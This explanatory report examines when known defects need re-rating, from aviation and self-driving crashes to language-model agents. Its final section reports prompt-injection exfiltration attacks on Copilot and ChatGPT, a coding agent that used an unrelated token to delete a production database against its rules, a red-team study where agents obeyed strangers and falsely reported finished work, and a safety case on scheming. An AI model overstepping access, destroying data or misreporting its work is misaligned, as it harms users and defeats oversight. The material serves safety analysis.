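A change can also reactivate a forgotten function. Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives these figures as an example of severe harm from a single faulty change.

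According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted completed trades and did not retest Power Peg, which relied on that count to stop sending orders. In 2012, it reused Power Peg's old activation flag for a new function but installed the new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the flag turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders.

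Nothing suggests that anyone at Knight had rated the broken stop check. If someone had rated it in 2005, "harmless, because nothing calls this code" would have been reasonable. That rating would have become wrong when Knight reused the flag, even though Power Peg's code had not changed.

### A checklist of triggers

This checklist covers the kinds of change in these cases, plus greater volume. Each change mainly affects one or two of the factors behind a rating.

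| Trigger | Factor most affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New input range | Exposure | MCAS starts to act at low speed |
| More authority | Severity, controllability | The stabilizer limit rises from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees |
| A safeguard or person removed | Controllability | MCAS no longer needs a high g-force as well as a high angle of attack |
| A new consumer of the output | Severity | Angle-of-attack readings start to move the stabilizer |
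| A dormant function made reachable | Exposure | Knight's reused flag activates Power Peg |
| Greater volume | Exposure | A model with the same error rate handles ten times as many requests |

The new trajectory of Ariane 5, which broke the assumption behind an accepted software weakness, would count as a new input range.

The triggers work best as factual yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the maximum stabilizer movement increase?" Answering "Did the hazard get worse?" requires an analysis that nobody has done yet. Boeing in effect answered that kind of question when it decided that high speed was the critical case. A yes to any trigger should reopen every rating that depends on the changed condition. The engineer may then find that nothing important has changed, record why, and leave the rating as it is.

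The decision also depends on what the engineer compares the new version with. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. But the tanker's MCAS read at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls. An engineer who compared the MAX with the tanker would have answered yes to "safeguard removed" more than once.

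The repairs restored several of these limits. The FAA (2020) describes software that compares both sensors, acts only once for each high-angle event and leaves the pilot enough control to fly the aircraft. Boeing also had to show that safe flight no longer depended on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

Changes inside the component are harder to put on a checklist. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that some of those abilities also make a product more useful, so the developer will try to improve them. The paper recommends that a safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A rating that depends on a model being unable to do something needs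 the same kind of condition, and somebody has to keep testing for it.

### Applying the checklist to a small change

Suppose a shop uses a language model to summarise 2,000 customer emails a day. About 1 summary in 200 contains the wrong order number. The shop rates this known limitation as low severity because staff open the original email before acting, so an error wastes about a minute of their time.

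A developer now adds one line of code that copies the order number from the summary into an empty field on the support ticket, to save typing. Nobody has changed the model, its instructions or its permissions. The checklist gives these answers:

- **New input range:** no, because the emails are the same.
- **More authority:** no on paper, since the model still only writes text.
- **Safeguard or person removed:** this depends on what reads the new field.
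- **New consumer of the output:** yes, so the developer has to find every program that reads it.
- **Dormant function made reachable:** yes. A search turns up an old refund script that runs whenever the field contains a number and the customer has ticked "refund". It has done nothing for years because the field was always empty.
- **Greater volume:** no.

The script never opens the original email, so the answer to the safeguard question also becomes yes. At the old error rate, 10 of each day's summaries contain a wrong order number. If 1 email in 20 asks for a refund and errors are equally likely for every email, the script will issue a refund against the wrong order about once every two days. Severity has risen from a wasted minute to lost money, and controllability is much worse because nobody checks the number before the refund goes out.

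The shop could disable the script or make it confirm that the order belongs to the sender. After either fix, the rating might well return to low, with a new condition on the record. Searching for other programs takes perhaps an hour and is easy to skip when the change is only one line.

### Three policies for re-rating

An organisation also needs to decide how many ratings to reopen and when. The three basic policies can require very different amounts of work. For example, a hypothetical product might have 300 known limitations and 40 releases a year, with each limitation taking half an hour to re-rate.

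Re-rating all 300 defects at each of the year's 40 releases means 12,000 re-ratings, or 6,000 hours, which is more than three people's full-time work. Because nobody has to predict which defects a change will affect, the policy can catch indirect effects and the combined effect of many small changes. But people who rate the same items 40 times a year would probably start copying the previous answer. The policy makes most sense for small defect lists, rare releases or very dangerous systems.

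Re-rating only what a change-impact analysis flags takes much less time. If the analysis takes two hours per release and flags 5% of the limitations, the yearly total is 380 hours. But the analysis has to flag the right ratings. US aircraft certification is broadly similar. A manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess the changed areas and whatever the change affects, but not the rest. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process for the MAX. It judged the process effective for separate changes, but inadequate for cumulative effects, interactions between systems and human factors.

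The panel recommended evaluating how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, and assessing changes with larger effects in more depth. A broad review of every change, followed by detailed work on only some, takes more effort than a narrow impact analysis but much less than repeating the whole assessment.

The third policy is to rate every defect for the worst plausible use from the start. This needs little re-rating later, and it appeals to a supplier who doesn't know where a component will end up. But most defects in a general-purpose component could kill someone in some plausible use. If 250 of the 300 limitations are "critical", the label no longer helps anyone choose what to fix first. The higher class can also be expensive to meet. In aviation, moving from major to catastrophic lowers the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000 and requires a design that survives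 any single failure.

A rating at the top of the scale can also hide the effect of a later change. Boeing had analysed a combined failure in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings, and had classed it as catastrophic, the highest class. Because of that rating, Boeing didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS made a failure of just one sensor far more dangerous, and a single failure is much more likely than two together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review advised the FAA to stop accepting analysis of a single worst case as a substitute for analysing the other cases.

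For most products, change-impact analysis with factual triggers looks like the best default. It also needs a separate record of each defect's worst plausible severity, so that a potentially fatal defect with a low rating stays visible without disturbing the ranking. All such defects then need re-rating at every major release, regardless of the impact analysis. If 20 of the 300 limitations qualify and there are four major releases a year, this adds 80 re-ratings, or 40 hours, a year. Most of the effort then goes to ratings that are low only because exposure is rare or a safeguard works, which a change of setting can most easily make wrong.

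### Triggers in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, some of these triggers create legal duties, mainly for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) must manage risks, keep technical documentation and, before selling the system, assess whether it conforms to the Act.

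Under the Act, a **substantial modification** is a change after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented don't count. This gives providers a reason to work out early which changes their evidence covers.

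Article 25 decides who carries the duties. An importer, distributor, user organisation or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, though a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
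3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, for example, can become the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate and supply the necessary information and technical access. It doesn't have to help if it clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. A company that reads only the marketing page could miss that exclusion and end up with all of a provider's duties and little help.

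The legal triggers are narrower than the engineering ones. The shop's refund script would probably not make its system high-risk, even if many customers received the wrong refund. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models treat a company that modifies a model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a payment system uses no training compute, but it can completely change how severe the model's errors are.

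The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Its original timetable applies most of the high-risk rules, including Article 25, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, however, the Commission proposed postponing those rules until as late as December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A company that modifies a system in late 2026 should therefore check the current text of the Act to see whether Article 25 applies yet.

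## Re-rating a car's perception system when the driver does less

Many cars can brake by themselves to avoid a crash. Their makers accepted that these systems would miss some obstacles, because catching more would also have meant more braking for no reason. That was a sensible choice when a person did the driving. It became doubtful once cars could also steer and control their speed for long stretches, because drivers paid less attention while remaining officially in charge. The change is easy to overlook because nobody removes a safeguard on a particular date.

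### Why automatic braking misses some obstacles

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) monitors the road ahead with a camera, radar or both. It warns the driver of an imminent crash, adds force if the driver brakes too gently, and brakes by itself if the driver does nothing. *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report on Tesla's cars by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, notes that engineers design the object-recognition software in these systems to avoid false alarms.

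If automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses an obstacle, an attentive driver is no worse off than in a car without AEB. But if it brakes hard for a shadow or a road sign, it overrides a driver who was doing fine, and another vehicle may hit the car from behind. False alarms also have far more opportunities to happen, because a car passes a huge number of harmless objects for each one it is about to hit.

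Suppose a car passes a million harmless objects and meets 10 obstacles that need emergency braking. Its maker can set it to brake more readily or less readily. One in 500 false brakings causes a crash, and so does every obstacle that both the car and the driver miss.

| | Reluctant setting | Eager setting |
|---|---|---|
| False brakings | 1 | 100 |
| Real obstacles missed | 4 | 1 |
| Expected crashes if the driver catches 99% of the misses | 0.04 | 0.21 |
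| Expected crashes if the driver catches 50% of the misses | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The reluctant setting leads to a fifth as many crashes as the other setting when the driver is attentive, but almost three times as many when the driver is inattentive. The two settings lead to the same number of crashes when the driver catches about 93% of the misses, so a fairly small loss of attention would make the original choice wrong.

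Tesla's 2016 system braked only if the camera and the radar agreed. Suppose that each sensor detects 95% of obstacles and raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, and that their errors are independent. Requiring agreement cuts false alarms to 0.01% but lowers detection to about 90%. If the system braked when either sensor raised an alarm, it would detect 99.75% of obstacles but raise false alarms for about 2% of harmless objects. Two sensors can therefore reduce either false alarms or misses, depending on how the software combines them.

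### The crash near Williston

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a semitrailer at 74 mph (119 km/h) on a highway west of Williston, Florida, as the truck was turning left across the car's path. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, was on. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found no record that the car's systems had detected the truck. The systems gave no warning and did not brake.

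Engineers had known about this weakness for years. In 2011, researchers on a project sponsored by the regulator reported that automatic braking worked for rear-end crashes. They had also tested the systems with a vehicle crossing the car's path, using a method they labelled "not validated". None of the systems could respond reliably at any setting, and they usually recognised the target very late or not at all. The researchers thought braking for crossing vehicles was unlikely to reach the market soon, partly because it would be hard to add without more false alarms.

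After the crash, NHTSA asked a dozen car makers and several major suppliers whether their systems were now designed to brake for crossing vehicles. None said they were, for model years up to 2016. NHTSA also tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. Both avoided most of the rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing or turning across its path. Tesla's camera software relied on a large collection of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and its radar was meant to detect vehicles moving along the road in the same direction, so neither was suited to detecting the side of a trailer crossing the road.

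Autopilot used the same forward camera and radar as its backup, the emergency braking, so the driver was the only independent safeguard. If these sensors could not recognise an object, both the cruise control and the emergency braking would miss it, much as one overflow shut down both of Ariane 5's inertial reference units.

That safeguard was weak. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a warning seven times and sounded a chime six times. Each time, the driver touched the wheel soon enough to prevent the next stage. Hands on the wheel are only a rough sign of attention, but the driver also neither braked nor steered, although NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

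Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, which vehicles enter and leave by ramps. Trucks would very rarely cross such roads, but the highway near Williston had ordinary junctions. Tesla's software did not enforce the manual's restriction. The NTSB found that the software treated the highway as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

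NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. The systems had performed as designed, braking for crossing vehicles was outside their expected abilities, and Autopilot required the driver's full attention. NHTSA called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable" and judged that Tesla had dealt with any unreasonable risk from misuse. It also calculated that Tesla's crash rate fell by almost 40% after the company installed automatic steering. This figure covers driving with Autopilot on and off, so it doesn't show how safe Autopilot was.

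The NTSB put more weight on the design. Its report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, gives the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from overreliance on the automation. A contributing factor was Autopilot's design, which let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. According to Goldin's *NTSB Cites Driver Errors, Overreliance on Automation, Lack of Safeguards*, the NTSB also warned that the risk of misuse would remain unless such systems restricted themselves to suitable conditions.

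The two agencies agreed on most of the facts but asked different questions. NHTSA looked for a defect, and a braking system that works as designed isn't obviously defective. Even so, NHTSA wrote that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect. The NTSB examined how the car and its driver worked together, which is more useful to someone re-rating a known limitation.

In September 2016, Tesla changed the timing of its warnings and temporarily disabled automatic steering for drivers who ignored several of them. This may have improved controllability, but a similar crash happened on 1 March 2019 near Delray Beach, Florida. A truck pulled out of a private driveway and across the highway in front of a Tesla Model 3. The car went under the trailer and lost its roof, and the driver died. Preliminary NTSB findings, described in Heavy Duty Trucking's *NTSB Findings Suggest Tesla's Autonomous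 Control Activated During Fatal Crash*, indicate that the car's automated control system was on. Two crashes are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that crossing trucks were still a deadly hazard for cars in this mode almost three years after Williston.

### What the new class would be

The ISO 26262 scheme for malfunctions can show how much the driver matters. For the hazard "the car does not brake for a vehicle crossing its path at highway speed", severity is S3 because the crash can easily be fatal. Exposure is E4 on ordinary highways, where drivers meet crossing traffic on almost every trip. Under the standard's guidance, controllability is roughly C1 if at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could.

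| State of the driver | Controllability | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and attentive | C1 | 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 | ASIL B |
| Supervising, sometimes distracted | C2 | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | ASIL C |
| Not watching, or absent | C3 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | ASIL D |

Either row, C2 or C3, could fit a car like the one at Williston. C2 could fit because most distractions are short. NHTSA cites a General Motors study in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less, and a driver who looked up after three seconds would still have had about four more to respond to that truck. C3 could fit because people may change their habits after months of driving in which the system makes no mistakes. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know whether more than one in ten experienced users would fail to react. Without such data, C3 is the safer assumption.

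Restricting the software to certain roads would help more than arguing about the driver. If it worked only on limited-access roads, crossing vehicles would be so rare that exposure might drop to E1. The class would then be A even with nobody watching (3 + 1 + 3 = 7). An instruction in the manual can't justify the lower exposure rating if drivers ignore it and the software still runs on other roads.

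These classes are illustrations, because ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. Tesla's braking system worked as intended, but its engineers had never intended it to handle crossing traffic. Such hazards come under ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), including performance limits and foreseeable misuse by drivers.

SOTIF doesn't use ASILs. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that a developer first checks whether severity and controllability are both above zero and, if so, must show that the remaining risk is acceptable. One possible criterion is that the new function must be at least as safe as a competent human driver or the system it replaces. The developer then turns the criterion into measurable targets for each type of situation and tests against them. Unlike under ISO 26262, low exposure alone can't end the analysis.

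Engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm describe how their QM-rated hands-off driving feature could switch on in the wrong place. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception system places it on the motorway, so the feature offers to take over the steering. The driver, who is responsible for deciding whether the road is suitable, accepts. Their main point is that the QM rating depends on the driver catching the mistake, but drivers may not know where the feature is safe to use.

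The paper's sample requirements show how much such a rating can leave to other safeguards. One allows the perception system to misjudge whether it is in a permitted area at most once in 10 hours, or once in 1,000 km at 100 km/h. The sample target for the whole system is at most one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. To meet that target, no more than one misjudgement in 1,000 could lead to such an event, and other safeguards or luck would have to deal with the rest. These figures are only examples, and the paper assumes rather than measures that the risk in its case is too high. It shows convincingly that a QM rating can hide a perception hazard, but not how common or how serious such hazards are.

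### Uber's trade in Tempe

At Williston, the car had taken over more of the driving, but its emergency braking was still a driver's aid. Uber's engineers, by contrast, were developing a system to drive by itself, and they left part of the emergency response to a person so that the system wouldn't brake unnecessarily.

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles, a modified Volvo SUV, killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier movement. It also assumed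 unknown objects were standing still. It therefore never predicted she would walk into the SUV's path.

The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. A feature called "action suppression" then held back hard braking for one second to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking that could make a crash less violent but not prevent it. The company said it left emergency braking to the operator to reduce "the potential for erratic vehicle behavior", according to a preliminary NTSB report quoted in Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018).

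Braking so late could still have made a large difference. The SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If a car at that speed began an emergency stop 1.2 seconds before it would have hit a pedestrian, it would instead hit them at roughly 20 mph, with around a quarter of the energy. This assumes that the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by about 7 metres per second every second.

Uber was relying on an operator who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

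Uber had weakened other safeguards as well. It had removed the second operator from its test vehicles and rarely checked what the remaining one was doing. It had also turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, whose radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors, according to IEEE Spectrum. There may have been a reasonable argument for each decision, but each relied on the remaining operator to make up for the lost safeguard. If someone had rated the defect "may not brake for a pedestrian outside a crosswalk" when there were two operators and Volvo's braking was on, Uber should have reassessed that rating after any of these changes.

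An automated vehicle that repeats the same test route will eventually meet pedestrians on it, although a low exposure rating might also have seemed reasonable for that stretch of road. The city counted 66 pedestrians there on one day in June 2018, and crash records from the previous ten years listed no pedestrian injuries.

The NTSB mainly criticized Uber's safety management rather than the software. It accepted that a system under development would have limitations and concluded that their risk depended on the safeguards in place. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's braking available during automated driving, put a second operator back in its vehicles and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

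### Linking missed frames to crashes

Herzberg died after a series of perception errors over several seconds, and a count of individual errors would not reveal such a series. Standard accuracy scores also treat most errors alike, so missing a parked car in a side street can count as much as missing a truck directly ahead. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proposed ISCaP, a method for working out which errors matter. It is a template for the part of a safety case that connects a perception component's errors to crashes of the whole vehicle.

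ISCaP is built around **hazardous misperception patterns**. Each pattern combines a driving scenario in which a particular action by the car would cause a crash with a sequence of perception errors that would lead the car to take that action. For example, a car waiting to turn left could pull into the path of an approaching car if its detector misses that car for several frames in a row, but the same errors would be harmless if the first car were parked.

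The risk from one pattern is the product of three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(errors | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and errors)

Of the three risk factors in ISCaP, the first is exposure, the second depends on the perception component, and the third is the chance that the errors end in a crash. ISCaP assumes an automated vehicle, but in a supervised car the driver's contribution would fit into the third factor. If drivers caught 99% of these errors, that factor could be no higher than 0.01. Without a driver it could rise to 1, which would make the risk 100 times as high with the same detector.

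The paper's case study concerns a car approaching a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Its detector processes 10 frames a second from a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. The calculation goes as follows:

1. In the worst case, losing 0.48 seconds of braking makes a crash unavoidable. That corresponds to 5 frames.
2. A separate tracking program remembers an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames are necessary.
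3. In tests, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raises these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
4. The approach lasts up to 55 frames. If misses are independent, the chance of at least 14 is about 1 in 87,000 for ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 for crowded ones.
5. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the overall chance is about 1 in 10,000 approaches.

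The authors assume a stopped vehicle at every intersection and 500 metres between intersections, which means one approach every 45 seconds. The result is an upper limit of about one crash per 125 hours of driving. That rate would be unacceptable, but it is based on several pessimistic assumptions. Almost 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, largely because there were only 67 crowded frames to test. Testing more crowded frames could lower the limit considerably without any improvement to the detector.

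Assuming that misses are independent could make the result far too optimistic. Salay and colleagues point out that a detector that misses an unusual-looking vehicle once will probably keep missing it. Fourteen misses in a row are then almost as likely as one, so for such a vehicle the chance in step 4 could be thousands of times higher. One example seems to be a trailer seen from the side by a system that had learned to recognise the backs of vehicles.

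ISCaP can save work when a detector changes, because its error patterns depend on the task and the vehicle. A new detector needs new error rates, but most of the argument can stay the same. A change to the vehicle requires more work. At higher speeds, for instance, fewer missed frames may be enough to cause a crash, so the error patterns need to be analyzed again.

### Controllability without a driver

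The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which included Autopilot in 2016, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. From Level 3, the system itself monitors the road. Schildbach expects the controllability rating at these levels to generally rise to C3, the class for situations that are hardest to control, because the person in the car may be unable to take over. Safety goals therefore tend to receive high ASILs.

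Parts outside the perception system may need re-rating too. In *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, Mohan (2018) argues that engineers must re-analyse existing parts that automated driving relies on, because those parts will inherit higher ASILs than their designers planned for. Drivers also notice problems that no sensor covers. Software may detect a short circuit in the entertainment system but not the fire it has started, which a driver would smell. An automated truck might need microphones to locate an approaching ambulance. Removing the driver can therefore make a rating wrong because nobody will notice the fault, even if the vehicle could have dealt with it.

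Rating every driverless hazard C3 would hide the difference between a vehicle with a good backup system and one with none. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing controllability into two parts. **Transferability** is how well the vehicle can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time, from T0 (a fully redundant system that keeps working) to T3 (no usable backup). **Predictability** is how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do, from P0 (good) to P3 (poor).

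The paper combines the two by adding a penalty to the transferability number, 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, up to a maximum of C3. A vehicle with a reliable but limited backup (T1) that sometimes behaves confusingly (P2) would be rated C2. With S3 and E4, that would give ASIL C instead of D.

They also compare the backup a car is designed to have with the one that tests support in a particular place. A robotaxi might be able to pull over after a fault on most roads, which could justify T1. On a bridge without a shoulder, it might only be able to stop in its lane, which is closer to T2. Recording this gap helps with re-rating, because the same backup may work less well when a company expands its service to a new city.

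The proposal is less helpful for missed objects. A backup takes over when a failure of the main system is detected, but a detector that overlooks a truck usually gives no sign of a problem. Unless an independent sensor detects the truck, the backup never takes over, and the hazard should probably stay at C3 however good the backup is. The evidence required under the proposal includes the time taken to detect a failure, so the method can account for this problem but doesn't solve it.

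The scoring rule is also provisional. The paper discusses an alternative that takes the worse of the two classes. A vehicle with T0 and P2 would be C1 under the first rule and C2 under the alternative, which for S3 and E4 raises the rating from ASIL B to ASIL C. A vehicle with T0 and P0 would be C0, which normally means QM even for a potentially fatal hazard. The paper therefore presents the combined score as additional evidence that doesn't replace the standard's own classification, and it forbids counting the same backup again as a later safety measure.

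Recent recalls of driverless robotaxis involved weaknesses of this kind. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA had opened an investigation a year earlier after several low-speed collisions, some with clearly visible objects that a competent driver would have avoided. Nobody was injured, and Waymo had updated the software before the recall. If the worst likely result were a minor injury (S1), the weakness would be rated QM at any exposure with an attentive driver (C1). Without one (C3), it would be rated ASIL A at E3 and ASIL B at E4. Severity would be much higher if the barrier were at a railway crossing.

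Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, recalled 270 vehicles in the same month after a collision in Las Vegas. A car had come out of a driveway and stopped at the edge of the road. The empty robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going and steered accordingly. It braked hard when the car stayed where it was, but still hit it. Unlike the Tesla at Williston, the robotaxi had detected the other vehicle, so a better detection rate alone would not have prevented the crash.

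## Re-rating a language model's known weaknesses when it can act

A chatbot's user has much the same role as a driver supervising a car that steers itself. The user reads each answer before acting on it, so developers could release models with known weaknesses they couldn't fully fix. Models invent facts, follow instructions planted in the text they read, and sometimes do more than anyone asked. In a chat, these weaknesses usually produce nothing worse than bad text.

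An agent has tools, credentials (passwords or tokens that let it into other systems), and often a memory that lasts between sessions, and people usually review its work less. These differences alone can change a weakness's rating. Only experiments can establish whether the model also makes more errors as an agent.

### Invented facts

Suppose an employee asks a model for a supplier's bank details, and the model makes up a plausible account number. In a chat, the employee sees the number and will probably compare it with an invoice before paying. If the model has a payment tool, it enters the number straight into a payment form. Because it uses the company's credentials, the bank receives a valid request from an authorised customer, and nothing looks wrong. If the model then saves the number as the supplier's details, it will pay the wrong account again next month, and anyone who checks the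 number will find that it matches the company's records.

The payment tool and the credentials raise severity, because a wrong account number now means a lost payment. Memory raises exposure, because an invented number, once stored, affects every later payment to that supplier. Controllability depended on an employee checking the number against the invoice, so it drops when the company stops asking for that check. If the payment tool accepted only account numbers from an approved list, most invented numbers would be harmless again without any change to the model.

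### Instructions planted in text

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Training teaches a model to favour the user's instructions, but the model can still treat a sentence in an email or on a web page as an instruction from the user. In a chat without tools, an attacker's text reaches the model only if the user pastes it in, and the result is usually just an odd answer.

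Two flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and documents, show how much a flaw's danger depends on the deployment. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one that a researcher reported in February 2024. Instructions in a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link, in a form the user couldn't see. The data left the company only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

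Aim Security then found EchoLeak, an attack that needed no click from the user. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), EchoLeak combined an attacker's email, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, the model's tendency to follow instructions in retrieved text, and a way to send an external request. Copilot fetched data from beyond the email and encoded it in a request that the attacker could observe. Microsoft fixed the problem and reported no known attacks on customers.

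Both flaws relied on the same weakness in the model. The click had been a person's last chance to stop the leak, so removing it worsened controllability even though the data at risk was much the same.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user connected it to Gmail and the web. Hidden text in an email could make the tool send inbox data to an attacker's address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that relied on monitoring its own network and computers as a safeguard might not have detected the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there is no public evidence that attackers used it.

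### Doing more than anyone asked

A model can overreach without any attacker involved. In a chat, it might rewrite a paragraph without being asked, and the user ignores the rewrite. An agent that meets an obstacle may get around it with whatever access it can find.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page says it was working on a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account called *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. His account and the later reports give this sequence:

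1. The agent had a problem with its credentials and searched local files for another way in.
2. It found a token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains, in a file unrelated to the task.
3. The token also allowed every other operation at Railway, the company's cloud provider, including deletion. Crane says that PocketOS didn't know this.
4. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's interface for programs (its API) carried it out without asking for confirmation.
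5. The command also deleted the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume.

An AI agent deleted PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds. It later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken explicit rules against destructive actions, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but if this account is right, the agent caused the loss by both inventing a fact and overstepping its authority.

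Railway eventually recovered the data. Its technical blog, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, acknowledged that users could undo a dashboard deletion within 48 hours, but that API deletions were immediate and permanent. If Railway had recorded the missing delay as a known limitation, a low rating might have seemed reasonable while most API calls came from scripts developers had written and tested. That rating would have made much less sense once agents could compose delete commands themselves.

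*Empty Pockets*, a column on the programming-mistakes site The Daily WTF, blames the people involved, because Railway issued tokens with unlimited powers and PocketOS kept one in its code. That's fair, and that unlimited access is also why the model's tendency to overreach needed a new rating, since overreach with a token that could only edit domains would have been a nuisance.

Other agents have caused similar damage. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes one such case, involving folders that link to other locations. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data-security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The count shows that the problem recurs, but calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely.

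### What happened when researchers tried to break agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that appear when a model has tools, memory and several people giving it instructions. They ran six agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to messaging, memory and other tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with its own storage, and could use email and the chat service Discord. The agents could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files containing their own instructions.

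Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents over two weeks in February 2026, and many tried to make the agents fail through impersonation, social pressure, planted instructions and attempts to exhaust the machines' resources. The team found at least ten significant security breaches and described eleven cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and passed unsafe practices to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not.

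In one case, a researcher gave a fictional password to Ash, an agent she didn't own, and asked it to keep the password secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password, but Ash had no tool for deleting emails. When she kept pressing, it offered to reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the setup and lost access to its mail, without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

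Ash asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the wrong person. Raters who list "asks before destructive actions" as a safeguard should also specify whose confirmation is required. False reports of completed work weaken controllability in a similar way, because a supervisor who trusts them has no reason to check the work.

In some ways, the agents acted less autonomously than the setup allowed. They rarely scheduled work for themselves and usually asked people for detailed instructions. Even so, when one was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same messages because nobody had specified when to stop.

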